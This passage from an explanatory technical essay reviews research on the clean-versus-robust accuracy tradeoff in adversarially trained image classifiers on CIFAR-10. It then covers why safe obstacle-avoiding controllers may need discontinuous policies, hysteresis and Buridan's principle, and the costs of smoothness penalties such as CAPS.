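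The averages also combine models from 2018 with much better ones from 2024. The mean clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models rose from 84.6% for those published in 2020 to 91.4% for those published in 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, which still seems to be the record at this radius. Its clean accuracy is about 2 points below that of ordinary WideResNets (95.3% to 96.0%), but 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model.

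RobustBench's entries end in 2024, so the comparison misses later work. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*). Its clean accuracy is about the same as that of ordinary WideResNets. An ordinary transformer trained on the same images might do better, so some loss may remain. But on CIFAR-10, the best robust models now lose little clean accuracy, though they still fail on about a quarter of the images under attack.

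### Fragile evidence in photographs

Tsipras and colleagues proved that robustness reduces clean accuracy when accurate predictions depend on many weak features that a small change can reverse. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found features in CIFAR-10 that partly fit this description. They ranked the 3,072 independent directions in which the images can differ according to how much the photographs vary along each one. A small alteration can overwhelm any information carried by a direction with little variation.

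When Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions with the most variation from the images, only about 2% of the variance remained. An ordinary network trained on these reduced images still classified about 85% of test images correctly. The last 1,024 directions contain just 0.02% of the variance, yet a network trained on them alone reached 39% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Prach and Lampert note that this is too little variance for robust classification, even of the training images.

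The directions with the most variation were much less useful. The first 16 contain about 72% of the variance. Using only these, an ordinary network fit at least 99% of the training labels but classified only about 43% of test images correctly. Prach and Lampert then combined these 16 directions with the 2,560 weakest ones. With this combination, an ordinary network reached 86% accuracy, while a network built to be robust reached a robust accuracy of 35%.

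Photographs contain fragile evidence that ordinary networks use and robust ones cannot. Robust networks may still be able to match ordinary ones in accuracy, because the same picture may also contain sturdier evidence for the same label. A robust network has to learn to use that evidence, which may take more training examples.

### How much more data helps

Prach and Lampert prove that a robust classifier can need an extreme number of training examples. In their construction, every input has many large coordinates, each +1 or −1, and one tiny coordinate whose sign is the label. The large coordinates also determine the label, but only through an arbitrary table with one entry for every combination. A classifier that uses the tiny coordinate is always right on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can defeat it by setting that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to rely on the table.

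With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large coordinates, so the table has about 4.2 million entries, and the examples cover at most 1.2% of them. A robust learner has to guess the rest, so its robust accuracy averages less than 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists. Li and colleagues used a similar arbitrary pattern to show that robust networks may have to be very large. Both results are worst cases, and real photographs are far more regular.

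Prach and Lampert trained robust networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, using the same total computation for each subset. Doubling the number of images raised certified robust accuracy, the share of images with a proven guarantee, by about 5 percentage points at an L2 radius of 36/255. More computation on the same images helped much less. The networks could already fit the training images robustly, so capacity did not limit their accuracy at this dataset size.

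Wu and colleagues' results show how training on generated images affects clean accuracy. They kept the transformer and the L∞ radius of 8/255 fixed and varied only the share of training images that came from a diffusion model, a program that generates new pictures. They measured robust accuracy with a 40-step gradient attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
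|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Clean accuracy rose by 17 points with no reduction in the radius. A fixed tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy would not allow both to rise. But not all of the 17 points had been lost to robustness. Transformers need a lot of data even for ordinary training, and Wu and colleagues did not report how an ordinarily trained version did on the same mixtures.

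Extra data also seems to have weakened the tradeoff within a single training method. In Zhang and colleagues' original experiments with TRADES, raising the penalty weight β improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Wu and colleagues trained with 50 million generated images, raising β from 2 to 6 lowered both clean accuracy, from 95.2% to 93.1%, and robust accuracy, from 71.2% to 70.7%.

Whether generated images count as more data is debatable. The diffusion model learned from CIFAR-10's training photographs, so its images contain no independent observations of cats or trucks. They spread what the model learned over many more training examples. The improvement could therefore be credited to a larger dataset or, as Yang and colleagues would have expected, to a better training method. Either way, the clean accuracy that these networks recovered had not been lost to an unavoidable conflict between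 robustness and accuracy.

Adding ordinary photographs without adversarial training improves robustness less, at least against larger, visible alterations. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on images with overlaid patterns, changed styles and other obvious alterations that left the subject recognizable. The attacks' success rate was 3.2 points lower for models with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points lower for models with ten times as many parameters. The models with more data also tended to be larger, so these figures do not cleanly separate the two effects.

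### Recovering clean accuracy by mixing two networks

An engineer can also recover clean accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), the combined probability of class i is

(1 − α) · gᵢ(x) + α · hᵢ(x),

where g gives the ordinary network's probabilities, h gives the robust network's, and α is the robust network's share of the vote. The combination keeps the robust network's label throughout the radius if α is at least one half and the robust network's leading class stays ahead by at least (1 − α)/α.

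In the proof, the worst an attacker can do to the ordinary network is make it fully confident in a wrong class, which adds 1 − α to that class's score. The robust network's lead contributes at least α · (1 − α)/α = 1 − α to the correct class, so the wrong class cannot overtake the correct one. With α = 0.8, for example, the robust network needs a lead of 0.25.

On unaltered images, the ordinary network can correct the robust one when the robust one has low confidence, because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) exaggerates this difference. It treats the ordinary network as fully confident in its chosen class, then transforms the robust network's scores so that the top class's lead grows if it is large and shrinks if it is small. The transformation has three adjustable numbers,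 and neither network needs retraining.

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS had 7.86 percentage points more clean accuracy than the leading single robust model and only 0.87 points less robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it reached 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. The earlier method, which uses a third network to choose α for each image, reached 85.21% clean and 38.72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100.

Using an ordinary network to correct a robust one raises clean accuracy with little loss of robust accuracy, because an image that the robust network already misclassifies counts as a failure whether or not anyone attacks it. If the ordinary network corrects the label, clean accuracy rises, and robust accuracy cannot fall on that image even if the new answer is fragile. A network with 75% robust accuracy fails under attack on 25% of images, but it could in principle classify all of them correctly when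 they are unaltered. Present losses of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 are much smaller than 25 percentage points, so the robustness that networks have achieved so far does not by itself force those losses.

Mixing does not make more images robust, however. It leaves the larger shortfall, in robust accuracy, about where it was.

### Why robust accuracy may level off near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether bigger networks and more data would eventually close the gap in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In more than 230 training runs at an L∞ radius of 8/255, they trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied image quality, measured by how closely the generated images' statistics matched those of real photographs.

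They then fitted formulas that predict a network's loss on attacked test images. For generated images of perfect quality, one of the formulas is

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and 0.48 is what remains when both are infinite. Lower-quality images raise that floor.

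The exponents are small, so the loss falls slowly as parameters and images are added. With 316 million parameters and 100 million images, the first term is 0.06 and the second is 0.14. Bartoldson and colleagues convert a loss into an approximate robust accuracy by multiplying it by −0.75 and adding 1.26, which gives about 74% for this model. Ten times as many images would add about 4 points, and ten times as many parameters would add about 2.

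When N and D are infinite, the same conversion gives about 90%. The exact height of this plateau is uncertain because it lies far beyond any network they trained. A second formula, which also fits the data well, has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which corresponds to about 87%. With images from one of their better real generators instead of perfect ones, the first formula levels off at about 84%. These figures are all for the same training method and type of network, so a better method could have a higher limit.

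The formulas were accurate enough to guide training. Based on them, the previous leading model seemed too large for the computation used to train it, and a network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computation, had robust accuracy about a point higher. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy, about 3 points above the previous record, and 93.68% clean accuracy. They estimate that matching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips.

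### Attacked photographs that no longer fit their labels

The plateau might come from a flaw in the formulas or from images that no classifier should be expected to get right. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack defeated their best network. Three team members labeled the attacked version of each image and recorded whether their confidence was high or low. They later labeled the originals. GPT-4, an AI model that can classify images, also labeled the attacked versions.

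On average, the three people labeled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. If they had labeled all the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would have been 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. But some of their errors had nothing to do with the attack. They also mislabeled about 11% of the original versions of the same images, which accounts for roughly 3 of the 9.5 points between their score and a perfect one.

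The researchers also counted invalid images, in which the labeled object was no longer recognizable. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelers (including GPT-4) got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. The other 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, including an attacked image of a horse, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest of the invalid images showed no clear object.

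A classifier that gave the deceptive images their original labels would score well on the benchmark but disagree with the people who looked at them. Tramèr and colleagues found the same excessive invariance on MNIST. On photographs, it occurs at the radius researchers normally use, but it is much rarer, affecting a few percent of images at most.

The study is small, and its 7.3% could be off in either direction. Three researchers who knew the purpose of the experiment are weak evidence for a human standard, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so some are hard to read even before an attack. On the other hand, AutoAttack was searching for images that would fool the network, and an attack designed to fool people might find invalid images within the same radius of some of the other 7,371 photographs. The close match between the human score and the predicted plateau may also be partly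 luck, because the predicted plateau varies so much with the choice of formula.

Gaziv and colleagues' experiments with people suggest that invalid images occur with high-resolution photographs as well as tiny pictures. Using ImageNet photographs, they found that alterations designed against a robust network misled people more easily than ones designed against an ordinary network. Bartoldson and colleagues summarize earlier experiments in which alterations designed against ordinary networks misled people only when they had little time to look. With robust networks, people could remain wrong even with extra time.

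The difference may arise because an ordinary network changes its answer in response to patterns that mean nothing to a person, so an attacker can fool it without altering the visible content. A robust network ignores most of those patterns, so an attacker has to change something closer to what people see. If so, the share of failures that come from invalid images should grow as networks become more robust, and the last points of robust accuracy on a benchmark will be the least meaningful. Still, Gaziv and colleagues needed changes well beyond the network's training radius to alter most people's answers, which fits the finding that most attacked CIFAR-10 images stay valid.

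### How much each cause can explain

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network falls 26.3 points short of perfect robust accuracy. Their counts allow a rough division of that shortfall.

| Reason for failure | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The network misclassifies the unaltered image | 6.3 |
| The attacked image is invalid | up to 7.3 |
| The network is right on the unaltered image but wrong on a valid attacked one | at least 12.7 |

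The second and third figures are limits because the network may already have misclassified some of the invalid images. Any such overlap would make the third figure larger.

Changed or unreadable labels therefore explain about 7 points of the missing robust accuracy if we count only invalid images, and at most about 10 if we count every human error. Removing the invalid images from the test raises the network's robust accuracy only from 73.71% to 79.49%, while the corresponding estimate for people rises to 96.46%. Most of the shortfall comes from mistakes on pictures that people can still read. This is roughly consistent with the scaling formulas, in which limited data and network size account for about 16 points under current training methods.

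Invalid attacked images cannot directly explain the loss of clean accuracy, because the clean test contains no attacked images. They could contribute indirectly through training. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce invalid images, and a network that learns the original labels for these images learns some wrong answers. On CIFAR-10 this harm must be fairly small, since Wu and colleagues' transformer reached 95.76% clean accuracy despite being trained this way.

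Better data, larger networks and longer training seem able to recover most of the clean accuracy that earlier robust models lost on CIFAR-10. The evidence is weaker for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where the measured losses are larger. Their classes include similar ones, such as maple and oak trees, and a smaller change to an image might turn one into the other. Wu and colleagues raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from the previous leader's 75.2% to 82.5%, so at least part of the loss was avoidable there too.

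### Small and faint objects

Benchmark photographs usually show one object that fills much of the frame. But in a street scene, the right answer may depend on a pedestrian who covers a few dozen pixels, so a small change to the image can erase the pedestrian.

How easily an attacker can erase an object from an image depends on the norm used to measure the change. Suppose an object covers k pixels and differs from a uniform background by c in each of the three color channels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Painting over it with the background color changes the image by c√(3k) in Euclidean (L2) distance. Erasing a 3 by 3 pixel patch with a contrast of 0.09 therefore takes a change of 0.47, which is within the L2 radius of 0.5 that researchers use for CIFAR-10. Under an L∞ limit of ε, an attacker can move the object's color and the background's color toward each other by ε each, which erases an object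 of any size if its contrast is at most 2ε. For ε = 8/255, that is about 6% of the full brightness range. An L0 limit of nine pixels would let an attacker erase the 3 by 3 patch at any contrast.

The reverse change adds a faint pedestrian to an empty road. If the original label is "no pedestrian", local robustness requires the classifier to keep that label after the pedestrian appears, so a classifier that meets the requirement misses the person. This can happen without an attacker, for example when someone in dark clothes steps onto an unlit road.

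CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to how often such cases arise, because its images are small and their subjects take up much of the frame. A low rate of invalid images on that benchmark does not show that the same radius is safe for a camera that has to detect distant people.

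## Must a safe controller make abrupt decisions?

The correct action can change abruptly when the scene does, as when a pedestrian steps onto an unlit road. It can also change abruptly when the scene varies smoothly. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle in the middle of the road and should pass it on whichever side the car is already on. Somewhere near the center, a tiny difference in position determines whether the car should steer left or right. A policy that blends the two actions there steers straight into the obstacle.

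### A car and an obstacle

Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to argue that some learned controllers need a discontinuous policy. (Safe reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, subject to constraints such as never colliding.)

Assume the car drives forward at a constant speed and cannot stop. Under a policy with a finite Lipschitz constant, the car's sideways position when it reaches the obstacle depends continuously on its sideways position at the start. Cars that start far to the left pass on the left, and cars that start far to the right pass on the right. A continuous function that takes values on both sides of the obstacle must also take every value in between, and because the obstacle has width, a whole range of starting positions leads to a collision.

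The smoother the policy, the wider this band. Let the obstacle extend 1 m to either side of the center of a 4 m wide road, treat the car as a point, and let the policy set the car's sideways speed. If the policy has Lipschitz constant L, the gap between two cars that start side by side can grow by a factor of at most e^(LT) in the T seconds before they reach the obstacle. The two cars that just clear the obstacle on either side end up 2 m apart, so at the start they are at least

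2e^(−LT) meters

apart, and every car between them crashes. A policy can achieve exactly this minimum by steering away from the center at a speed of L times the car's distance from it, then easing off once the car is clear. The table assumes that T is 4 seconds and that starts are spread evenly across the road.

| L (per second) | Width of the band of colliding starts | Share of all starts |
|---|---|---|
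| 0.5 | 27 cm | 6.8% |
| 1 | 3.7 cm | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0.7 mm | 0.02% |

Halving L from 1 to 0.5 makes the band seven times as wide, and training methods that penalize abrupt actions tend to lower L.

A continuous policy can avoid a collision if the task allows it to stop. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) describes a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road. If the driver can brake, the car's speed can depend continuously on how close its path comes to the tree, so that the car always stops before it would hit the tree. However, it may sit there for a long time while the driver decides which way to go.

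Always passing on the left is also continuous, and it is safe if there is enough room. But a car that starts at the far right then has to cross the whole road. Zou and colleagues prove that if the best routes pass the obstacle on both sides, no continuous policy can follow all of them, so a safe continuous policy has to take some worse routes.

### Why a hole in the space forces a jump

Sontag (1999), in *Stability and Stabilization*, presents a more general result that also applies to machines that can stop. In his illustration, a dog runs toward a motionless cat on the far side of an obstacle. At some position the dog has to switch between going left and going right. The following conditions cannot all hold:

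1. The space in which the system moves has a hole, such as a plane with an obstacle removed.
2. The policy is continuous and depends only on the current state, so it has no memory.
3. The system reaches the goal from every allowed state, and if it starts near the goal it stays near it.

Sontag treats this as a case of a theorem by the mathematician John Milnor. If conditions 2 and 3 hold, a smooth, reversible stretching can turn the set of starting points that lead to the goal into ordinary unbounded space. Such a stretching cannot remove a hole, so the set cannot have one.

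For a plane, the proof idea is to start a robot at every point of a closed loop around the obstacle and have them all follow the policy. Neighboring robots stay close together because the policy is continuous, so the robots always form an unbroken loop. The loop never touches the obstacle because the policy is safe. After enough time, all the robots are in a small patch around the goal, where the loop can shrink to a point. But a loop around an obstacle cannot shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle, so no such policy exists. Zou and colleagues use the same argument to prove that no continuous policy is feasible when the possible starting points surround the obstacle.

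In three dimensions a loop can slip over the top of a ball-shaped obstacle, so the argument needs a closed surface around the obstacle instead. Lamport gives a version of this for an airplane that must fly past a balloon. The pilot can turn, climb or dive, so the choice is no longer between two separate options. Some starting positions still lead to a collision if the airplane cannot stop and if, when it starts far enough to the left, right, top or bottom, it passes the balloon on that side. The starting positions along the edges of a large enough rectangle then all lead safely past the balloon, and the positions where these airplanes pass it form a closed curve around it. As the rectangle shrinks to a point, so does the curve, which must sweep across the balloon on the way.

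A controller may have to change its action abruptly even in open space. Sontag gives the example of a shopping cart that can roll forward and turn but cannot slide sideways. To reach a spot directly beside it, the cart must first turn one way or the other. A test by the control theorist Roger Brockett shows that no continuous, memoryless policy can park it. If a continuous policy makes a system settle at a goal, the system moves inward everywhere on some closed surface around the goal. The motion still points inward after adding a tiny constant push, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees a state inside the surface where the policy's motion exactly cancels the push. The system must therefore be able to move with every sufficiently small velocity near the goal. The cart fails this test because it cannot move sideways without turning.

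*Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilization and Safety* (Kvalheim and Koditschek, 2021) extends Brockett's test from single goal points to larger sets of goal states. It also derives a test for policies that must keep a system out of a dangerous region. Engineers can use such tests to rule out a continuous policy before using computing time to search for one.

Sontag notes that a policy that also depends on time can often overcome obstructions like the cart's. Such a policy does not help with a physical obstacle, because the loop argument still applies if all the robots start at the same moment.

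### What a continuous policy can still do

If a robot can stop, a continuous policy can steer it safely to the goal from almost every starting position. Wang and Tayebi (2024), in *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance*, cite a result that, among round obstacles, each obstacle adds at least one saddle point, a resting point that attracts the robot along some directions and repels it along others. The starting positions that lead to a saddle point have zero total area, so a randomly placed robot has zero probability of getting stuck.

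A robot that starts near this set can still be delayed. If its distance from the set grows in proportion to e^t, with t in seconds, a robot that starts 1 mm away needs 6.9 seconds to get 1 m away, and one that starts a thousandth of a millimeter away needs 13.8 seconds. Disturbances are a more serious concern. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas, 2021) points out that under any continuous policy of this kind, arbitrarily small adversarial disturbances can trap the robot away from its goal.

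Neural networks are usually continuous, so they can only approximate a jump with a steep slope. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (2026) shows that network policies can still converge to a discontinuous best policy if the system has zero probability of being exactly at a jump when the policy acts. For a car that cannot stop, a steeper slope makes collisions rarer, but at any finite slope some starting states still lead to a collision.

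### Evidence from learned controllers

Zou and colleagues trained a controller whose actions can change abruptly. Their method, multimodal policy optimization (MUPO), uses a network that outputs two candidate actions and a weight for each. The controller takes the action with the larger weight. As the car moves across the road, the weights change smoothly, but the chosen action switches abruptly where the weights are equal. They limited the network's Lipschitz constant so that neither candidate action could approximate this jump with a steep slope. They also changed the training objective, because the usual one tends to produce only one good option.

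The method was tested in two simulated driving tasks. In "Bypass", the car has to get around a stationary obstacle and return to its path. In "Encounter", another vehicle approaches from the left, and the car can either accelerate to pass ahead of it or slow down to let it through. The comparison methods, SAC and DSAC, learned continuous policies.

With random starts, DSAC earned about as much reward as MUPO and seemed just as safe. But when the researchers started the car in the Bypass task at the center of the road and 1 cm to either side, DSAC's continuous policy violated the safety constraint, while MUPO steered clearly around the obstacle. Zou and colleagues describe the probability of such a violation from a random start as extremely low, since the dangerous starts lie within a centimeter of each other. They also tested a continuous policy and a policy with a jump on a wheeled robot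 moving at 0.3 m per second toward a square obstacle. With the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started to one side but hit it when it started in the center. With the other policy, it avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried.

These results show that a learned continuous policy can have a gap that random testing misses. They do not show that every continuous policy would fail at Bypass. One that always passed on the left might be safe, but training had favored shorter routes on both sides.

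*Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts* (Tang and Hauser, 2018) provides more extensive measurements. Tang and Hauser used numerical optimization to compute the best trajectories for many starting conditions, then trained networks to predict the trajectory for a new one. In one approach, they trained a single network on all the trajectories. In the other, a mixture of experts, they first sorted the trajectories into groups within which the trajectories vary continuously, such as paths that pass an obstacle on the same side. They then trained a separate network for each group and a classifier to choose which network to use.

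One task was to swing a pendulum upright. It can turn either way, so its final angle may be 180° or −180°. Both are upright, but their average, 0°, is straight down. Near the point where the best direction changes, the single network tended to predict a final angle between the two. Another task was to fly a quadcopter around a sphere. As the starting height changes, the best path flips from above the sphere to below it, and the single network predicted a path through the sphere.

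| Task | Single network | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, successful attempts | 71.7% | 99.8% |
| Car that must stop at a set position and heading, successful attempts | 67.3% | 99.8% |
| Quadcopter without an obstacle, successful attempts | 100% | 100% |
| Quadcopter with an obstacle, average greatest depth inside it | 0.315 | 0.043 |

The depths are in the simulation's length units, in which the spheres have radii from 1 to 5. The third row is a useful control because a single network already succeeds every time there and the mixture has no advantage. The mixture still grazed obstacles, so Tang and Hauser recommend adding a safety margin or a separate system for avoiding nearby objects.

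The mixture's classifier sometimes chose the wrong group, but this did little harm because the two options are almost equally good near the switching point. The pendulum still ended upright after a slightly longer swing. Blending the options was much worse. When Tang and Hauser retrained the classifier and experts together to reduce the average prediction error, the error fell from 0.030 to between 0.026 and 0.028, but successful pendulum attempts also fell, from 998 out of 1,000 to between 896 and 969. A prediction halfway between two good answers can lower the average error even when following it would fail.

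More recent robot policies often generate actions by random sampling, so a single policy can produce several routes. Sampling alone does not make these policies safe around new obstacles. *CS-Pi* (2026) compares ways of steering such a policy past obstacles absent from its training. Three methods reached the goal without a collision in at least 99% of attempts, while three others did so in at most 79.4%. Some of the less successful methods produced paths that cut through the obstacle.

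Considering several routes also helps a robot avoid stopping before it reaches its goal. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026), a filter that checks a policy's planned motion for safety succeeded in 98 or 99 of 100 scenarios, depending on how far ahead it checked, and had no collisions. In one episode with a wall in the way, a filter that considered only one route stopped before reaching a goal, while the filter that considered several reached it.

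Making a controller safe can also worsen its performance. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) built safety constraints into a network that steered a wheeled robot past three obstacles. The network's violation rate was zero, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary network trained with penalties. But it scored about twice as high on a measure based mainly on distance from the goal, where lower is better.

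### When noise makes a controller waver

When a controller jumps between actions, a small measurement error near the switching point can reverse its action. Suppose a car is slightly left of center but its sensor places it slightly to the right. The controller steers right, back toward the center. If the next error has the opposite sign, the controller steers left. Control engineers call this rapid switching "chattering." A car that keeps alternating between left and right goes straight on average, so chattering can cause the collision that the jump was supposed to prevent.

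With random errors, the car would usually drift off to one side eventually. Sontag's example assumes errors that consistently make the system appear to be on the wrong side. An attacker who can disturb the controller's observations could produce such errors deliberately.

A controller without memory cannot always avoid this weakness. Sontag reports a theorem for systems whose motion depends linearly on the control. If any memoryless policy tolerates small measurement errors however often the controller takes a reading, there is also a memoryless policy that is smooth everywhere except possibly at the goal. So where no such smooth policy exists, a memoryless policy with a jump cannot reliably tolerate small errors.

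One remedy for wavering is to take readings less often. Suppose the sensor is wrong by at most 5 cm and the car moves sideways at 50 cm per second. The car is 2 cm left of center, but the sensor places it 3 cm to the right, so the controller steers right until the next reading, 0.3 seconds later. By then the car is 13 cm right of center, and a 5 cm error can't make it appear to be on the left. The controller therefore keeps steering right, even though the left side was more convenient. The interval between readings must be long enough for the car to move clear of the error, but short enough for the controller to respond to real changes.

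### Memory with hysteresis

Hysteresis is a rule that keeps the current choice until there is clear evidence for changing it. The controller stores its choice and uses two thresholds instead of one. For example, suppose positive readings are centimeters to the left of center, with errors of up to 5 cm as before. A controller that has chosen left changes to right only when a reading falls below −10, and changes back only when a reading rises above 10. The table shows its choices for six readings near the center, starting from left.

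| Reading (cm) | 3 | −2 | 4 | −4 | −1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | left | right | left | right | right | left |
| With hysteresis | left | left | left | left | left | left |

The controller without memory changes its decision four times, and the one with hysteresis never does. Noise alone cannot make the second controller switch back and forth. A reading below −10 means the car is really more than 5 cm to the right, and a reading above 10 means it is really more than 5 cm to the left. The car must therefore move at least 10 cm between switches.

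Wang and Tayebi use a more general rule. Let V(x, θ) measure how far the system is from its goal in state x if it follows option θ. The controller switches to the best option only when

V(x, θ) − (the smallest V(x, θ′) over all options θ′) ≥ δ,

where δ is a fixed positive amount. Between switches V never rises, and each switch lowers it by at least δ. The number of switches therefore cannot exceed the starting value of V divided by δ. If V starts at 10 and δ is 0.5, the controller switches at most 20 times.

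Berkane and colleagues prove that a controller with hysteresis can guide a robot to its goal from any starting point outside the obstacles. The controller has one mode for heading straight to the goal and two for going around an obstacle, and it stores which mode it is in. The proof assumes an idealized robot that can immediately move in any direction, and non-overlapping ellipsoidal obstacles.

These controllers do not contradict the theorem about holes, which applies only to policies without memory. The stored choice must also be able to jump, because if it changed continuously from a fixed initial value, the loop argument would still apply.

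Hysteresis is safe only if both options are acceptable between the two thresholds. This is true of a car that can pass an obstacle on either side, but a car that must brake within 30 m of an obstacle has to be braking at 29 m. An engineer can still use hysteresis by placing both thresholds on the cautious side, for example by starting to brake at 30 m and releasing the brake only beyond 35 m. This causes some needless braking between 30 and 35 m. Both distances also need an extra allowance for sensor error.

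A controller can make an abrupt decision and still move smoothly. Wang and Tayebi add a mechanism to smooth the control input, so the stored choice switches instantly while the command changes gradually. A limit on how fast the action may change over time therefore still allows the decision to jump, but a Lipschitz bound on a memoryless policy does not, because it limits how much the action may differ between two nearby states.

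### Buridan's principle and the time to decide

Lamport argues that no physical device can always make a discrete choice from a continuous input within a fixed time. He names this principle after Jean Buridan, the medieval philosopher associated with the story of a donkey that starves between two equally distant bales of hay. Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and the donkey's position after a fixed time depends continuously on where it starts. A donkey that starts at either bale stays there. So however long the fixed time is, some donkeys that start between the bales will not have reached either one by the end of it.

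The same argument applies to a driver at a railroad crossing without a gate who must decide whether to cross before a train arrives. Stopping whenever the choice is unclear does not solve the problem, because the driver must still decide whether it is unclear, and that decision also depends on a continuous input. Randomness does not help either. A ball will not stay balanced on a knife edge if the edge vibrates, but if the ball starts at a random position, the vibration is as likely to bring it into balance as out of it.

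Computer engineers ran into this problem when designing circuits that check for signals from outside devices. If a signal arrives just as the circuit checks for it, the circuit can produce an intermediate voltage, which some parts of the computer read as 0 and others as 1. Lamport thinks some early computers probably failed once or twice a week for this reason. Hysteresis has the same problem, because a circuit has to compare a continuous sensor signal with a threshold or convert the signal into a number.

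In a well-designed circuit, however, the probability of remaining undecided falls exponentially with the time allowed. Engineers therefore make this risk much smaller than that of other faults by giving the circuit slightly more time. Lamport leaves open whether such indecision has caused accidents at railroad crossings, since investigators do not look for it.

Extra time helps the car in the same way. With L at 1 per second, if the car begins to steer 4 seconds before reaching the obstacle, the starting positions that lead to a collision form a band 3.7 cm wide. If it begins 8 seconds before, the band shrinks to 0.7 mm.

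## Do smoothness penalties make learned controllers worse?

Engineers who train controllers often add penalties that make the policy flatter, but a car that cannot stop needs a steep or discontinuous policy near the center of an obstacle. In experiments, such penalties have sometimes raised a controller's reward and sometimes cut it by more than half. The effect depends on how strong the penalty is, which changes in action it discourages, and how the controller learns.

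### Why engineers penalize abrupt actions

Reinforcement learning rewards a controller for completing a task, usually regardless of how jerky its commands are. The resulting controllers often swing their commands back and forth many times a second. This may not matter in simulation, but on a real machine it wastes power, overheats motors and wears out parts. The problem tends to get worse when a controller moves from simulation to hardware, where sensor noise and slightly different physics produce states that were not in its training.

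Jitter can appear even without noise. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout et al., 2020) describes a task in which a controller moves toward a target, and each action moves it by exactly the amount chosen. The ideal action equals the remaining distance, so the ideal policy is a straight line with slope 1. Standard algorithms instead learned a nearly all-or-nothing response, which made the controller oscillate around the target. In this task, the smoother policy is also the more correct one.

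Their method, CAPS (conditioning for action policy smoothness), subtracts two penalties from the objective J that training maximizes:

J − λ_T · ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S · ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖.

Here π is the policy, s_t is the state at step t, and s̄_t is the same state with random noise added. The temporal term, weighted by λ_T, penalizes differences between successive actions, and the spatial term, weighted by λ_S, penalizes differences between actions at nearby states. Neither term depends on whether the right action differs between the two states, just as local robustness does not depend on the true label.

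Engineers could instead filter a trained controller's output. But a network trained without a filter learns to act as if the machine will respond immediately, and in one of Mysore and colleagues' tests, adding a filter caused a complete loss of control.

### What CAPS cost a drone

Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on a quadrotor drone that had to rotate as a pilot commanded. They compared CAPS with Neuroflight, an earlier neural controller, and with a PID controller, a conventional design that reacts to the current error, its running total and its rate of change. The last column shows their measure of jerkiness, which is higher when the motor commands contain more high-frequency movement.

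| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both penalties) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS used 79% less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79% higher. Mysore and colleagues considered an error below 10 degrees per second acceptable for flight.

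The penalties may not be responsible for all of the extra error. Neuroflight's training used a much more elaborate reward, and the table compares its single best controller with the average of ten CAPS controllers. All ten CAPS controllers were fit to fly, while only a handful of Neuroflight's were. In a fairer comparison, done in simulation, controllers trained on the same simple reward tracked commands about equally well with and without CAPS, but those with CAPS needed less than a fifth of the peak motor output.

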